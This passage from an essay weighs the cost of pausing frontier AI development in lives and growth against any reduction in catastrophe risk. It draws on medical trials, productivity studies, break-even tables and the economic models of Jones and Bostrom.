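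James Pethokoukis hoped above all for faster growth. Two days before the letter reached the press, he wrote that generative AI might greatly speed up growth in American productivity, or output per hour of work, after half a century of slow gains. Daniel Castro told him for *No to the AI Pause* that the biggest effect of slowing AI would be to delay its use in health care, education and other areas.

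The harm a delay does depends on what happens next, as Pethokoukis's question about pausing mRNA research illustrates. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year. A six-month delay at the end of 2020 would therefore have led to millions more deaths. The same delay in 2017 might have led to almost none, if the researchers had caught up before the pandemic.

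### What would have continued during a pause

The R Street authors conceded that many of the breakthroughs they described would "already take years" to reach the public. Castro also thought that health care and education might be slowest to change because they are highly regulated. A delay can still do harm when adoption is slow. If a hospital needs five years to adopt a new system, a system that arrives six months late reaches patients six months late, unless the hospital would have spent those six months waiting for something else anyway, such as a regulator's approval.

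A better reason to expect little loss from the delay is that most work on AI would have continued. thezvi pointed out that companies could have kept collecting data, refining their models and building plug-ins. They could have used the spare computing power for GPT-4, then trained GPT-5 six months later with methods improved by almost six months of work. He expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress.

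Some of the critics' examples fit his account. Fast Company's *POV*, an opinion piece against the pause, quoted Andrew Ng's tweet that "Improving GPT-4 will help," which FLI had asked the laboratories to do. The programs that look for early signs of cancer in medical scans are far smaller than GPT-4, so the proposed pause would not have affected them.

thezvi noted that the point applies both ways. If GPT-5 would have arrived almost as soon and been almost as good, any danger from it would have arrived almost as soon too. A pause that costs little because little stops may also achieve little. His own case for it survives this, since he valued it mainly as practice in cooperation. It is harder for an opponent to claim both that six months would have accomplished nothing and that it would have done great damage, unless he expects the pause to last much longer.

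### Measured benefits and forecasts

Some medical benefits of AI are now well documented. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists screened for breast cancer either in the usual way or with an AI program that helped them read the X-rays. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and required 44 percent fewer readings. This is good evidence of better detection, though not yet of fewer deaths. The trial began in 2021 with a program made for mammograms, so a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have delayed it.

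A study in Kenya is closer to what the critics had in mind. In July 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics, reported on about 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with help from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment. Their patients did not report significantly better health, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. But a pause might well have delayed a tool like this by some months.

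The evidence on productivity is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant using a model older than GPT-4 helped them resolve about 15 percent more problems an hour. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed workers in Denmark through 2024 and found that chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. Neither result suggests that half a century of slow growth has ended, and in 2026 Cochrane still could not see AI in the productivity statistics.

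The largest claims are forecasts. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching Its Full Potential in Healthcare?* (2026), a column against slowing AI, cited an estimate that wider use of AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Nikhil Sahni and colleagues published that estimate in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, and based it on technology that already existed. If they were right, hospitals could have made all of those savings during a pause.

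The column also reported that the American drug regulator had authorised 1,614 medical devices with AI by June 2026, and that 76 percent of doctors saw advantages in AI for patient care, up from 65 percent a few years earlier. These figures show that doctors are adopting AI and like it, but not how many patients it has helped or how many of the devices needed a model stronger than GPT-4.

So the measured benefits give little reason to think that six months without stronger models would have led to many more deaths in 2023. They are much weaker evidence about delaying a future system that could do medical research by itself, and most of the expected benefit comes from such a system.

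### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation shows how much good a pause would have to do to make up for its cost. The numbers in it are illustrative, not estimates. A pause is worthwhile if

cut in the risk of catastrophe × lives at stake > lives lost to the delay

Suppose that advanced AI would save 1 million lives a year, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that the pause would delay every benefit by six months. Because of the delay, 500,000 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. The pause would prevent as many deaths, on average, if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.00625 percentage points, or one chance in 16,000.

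If there is also a 5 percent chance that the pause lasts a further 20 years, the expected delay grows by one year. The expected loss rises to 1.5 million lives and the break-even cut to 0.01875 points. Two-thirds of that loss comes from a long pause that probably won't happen, which is why the dispute over permanence matters so much.

The benefits could also be much larger. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, the break-even cut is 62 times as large:

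| Delay | Lives lost if AI saves 1 million a year | Cut in risk needed | Lives lost if AI prevents all deaths | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 500,000 | 0.00625 points | 31 million | 0.39 points |
| Six months, with a 5% chance of 20 more years | 1.5 million | 0.01875 points | 93 million | 1.2 points |
| Eighteen months | 1.5 million | 0.01875 points | 93 million | 1.2 points |
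| Ten years | 10 million | 0.125 points | 620 million | 7.8 points |

Scott Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent. On the smallest figure in the table, a six-month pause breaks even if it lowers that chance by 0.00625 percentage points, or one part in 3,200 of the risk Alexander estimated. Robin Hanson saw little risk. If the total risk is below 0.00625 percentage points, even a pause that eliminated it would do more harm than good.

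The calculation is more sensitive to whether a pause lowers the risk at all. If there is a 60 percent chance that a pause cuts the risk by 0.1 points and a 40 percent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected cut is 0.02 points, barely enough to justify a pause in the second row of the table. If a pause is more likely to raise the risk by that amount than to lower it, the expected risk goes up, and no calculation of this kind can justify a pause of any length.

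A pause could raise the risk in several ways besides a compute overhang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make existential risk an academic subject, listed some of them in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). An exemption for national security might push AI work into the military. Badly designed rules might produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work. People might stay exposed for longer to dangers that better AI would have helped them handle.

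The Cato Institute (2026) gave an example of that last danger in August, after the summer's break-ins. It argued that attackers can make up for weaker models with more human labour, so defenders need the most advanced models to stay ahead. This is a strong argument against keeping such models from defenders, but a weaker one against a pause in training, which would also hold back attackers' future models and leave defenders with the models they already have.

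### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied the trade-off without counting only lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Charles Jones, who teaches at Stanford, assumed in his simpler model that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a constant yearly risk that everyone dies. People should keep using it as long as

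yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

A year of life is worth about $250,000 in America, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, multiplying it by six gives 12 percent, and people should stop at once. If the risk is 1 percent, the result is 6 percent, so they should carry on. But as they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when it reaches ten times their yearly consumption.

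How long people should use AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which economists consider at least as realistic, people should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Jones said he had made up both yearly risks for illustration.

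In his other model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI the economy grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| How fast extra consumption loses its value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
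| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. To one person, a lower chance of dying from cancer is worth as much as an equal cut in the chance of dying with everyone else. Jones's results therefore support the critics' emphasis on medicine more than Pethokoukis's emphasis on growth. In the bottom two rows, if lifespans did not increase, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1 or 2.6 percent risk of everyone dying.

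Jones did not model a six-month pause, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Losing six months of growth that was 8 percentage points higher would leave people about 4 percent poorer than without a pause. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, that loss is equivalent to at most 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. This is over 100 times the smallest break-even figure above, but only because of the assumption that 10 percent growth would have started right away. Nobody has measured growth close to that from AI.

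He also noted that delaying AI may be best while people can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the work to pauses, and a correction in August 2025 found that some pause was best under certain assumptions. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculated that an American should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In most of the cases he considered, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

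In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley used the cost-benefit methods that governments already apply to reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. Both results weaken the complaint that only people with an unusual concern for the far future could want to slow AI. But one can support funding for safety research without supporting a pause.

### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

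Bostrom's working paper is the strongest published version of the argument from lost benefits. He counted only people who are already alive, and compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if

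(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it says little about a pause. Bostrom went on to ask how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. His formula comes down to a simple rule: wait as long as

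r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the risk of a disastrous launch, and r is the rate at which research lowers that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. The left side is the safety gained by waiting a year, and the right side is roughly the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have gone well.

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch immediately when the starting risk is 5 percent, after about eight months when it is 20 percent, and after more than nine years when it is 50 percent. The best wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

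These delays are probably too short. Bostrom converted 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate, so he assumed that 2.5 percent of people, or 200 million, die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than a third of that over a year, because most people alive today are fairly young. At a death rate of 1 percent, which is still above the real one, the same rule gives a delay of nearly nine years instead of eight months.

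In his more detailed models, the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, which was also the argument for a "surgical" pause in the 2023 debate. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". FLI's pause would have come much earlier. He also warned that if people later judged a pause pointless, they could be unwilling to pause again.

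Olle Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations, whom Bostrom had emphasised for most of his career. He doubted that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks in return for a very long life. He also raised the question of consent, which Bostrom had not discussed, and thought that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

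The objection about future people is fair, because counting them reverses the result. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely and future people count. He now says openly that he left them out. In a LessWrong discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that leaving them out is the correct view or the one he would endorse overall. His figures are evidence against assuming that delay does no harm, but he did not offer them as a recommendation.

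### The argument over longer pauses

Matthew Barnett makes a broader claim than Jones or Bostrom, that stopping AI would be like halting technology itself. He expects AI that can replace human workers to raise growth about tenfold, so that nearly all progress would eventually depend on it. He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. He also gives moral weight to future digital minds, so he does not think human extinction would end everything valuable, though he would still consider a violent AI takeover a terrible tragedy.

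His comparison is convincing for a decades-long ban. But if everyone had stopped building larger power stations for six months in 1880 and kept improving the existing ones, people would probably have had electric light a few months later. Barnett's argument is a reason to think each year of delay would do more harm, but not that a short pause would be more likely to become a long one.

By September 2026 people were arguing about longer delays. An episode of ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology and China, discussed what an eighteen-month pause "costs in cancer cures". In the illustrative table, such a pause leads to 1.5 million deaths if AI would save a million lives a year. A six-month pause with a 5 percent chance of lasting 20 more years leads to the same expected number of deaths, so a critic who fears a small chance of permanence should be about as worried by a guaranteed year and a half.

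The Townhall column warned that a slowdown would mean missed insights and delayed diagnoses. It sensibly complained that people treat every kind of AI as one technology, but then made the same mistake about Amodei's proposal, which covered the most advanced models and not medical tools in general. Its best example was OpenAI's report that researchers were already using a general-purpose frontier model to look for antibiotics. A slowdown at the frontier could delay work like that.

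Emilia Javorsky, a physician who works for FLI and lost her father to cancer, took the opposite position in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. New drugs need years of human trials. If there are already more promising drugs than anyone can test, a model that generates more won't save many lives, so delaying it won't cause many deaths. If medicine instead lacks good ideas, the loss could be close to the full eighteen months. Even Bostrom doubted that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because of those trials.

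Delay could also harm AI subscribers and laboratories trying to catch up. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month, claiming that an illegal agreement to slow down would delay improvements to the AI subscriptions they pay for, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimated that his laboratory was about six months behind the leaders and feared that a freeze would keep it there. His objection is valid against a freeze that stops every laboratory where it is, but not against FLI's limit, which left laboratories that were behind room to catch up.

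Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wanted a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and prevent all deaths, that delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 8 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. Many people who want such a delay believe the risk is well above that, but they also have to show that ten more years would reduce it by that much.
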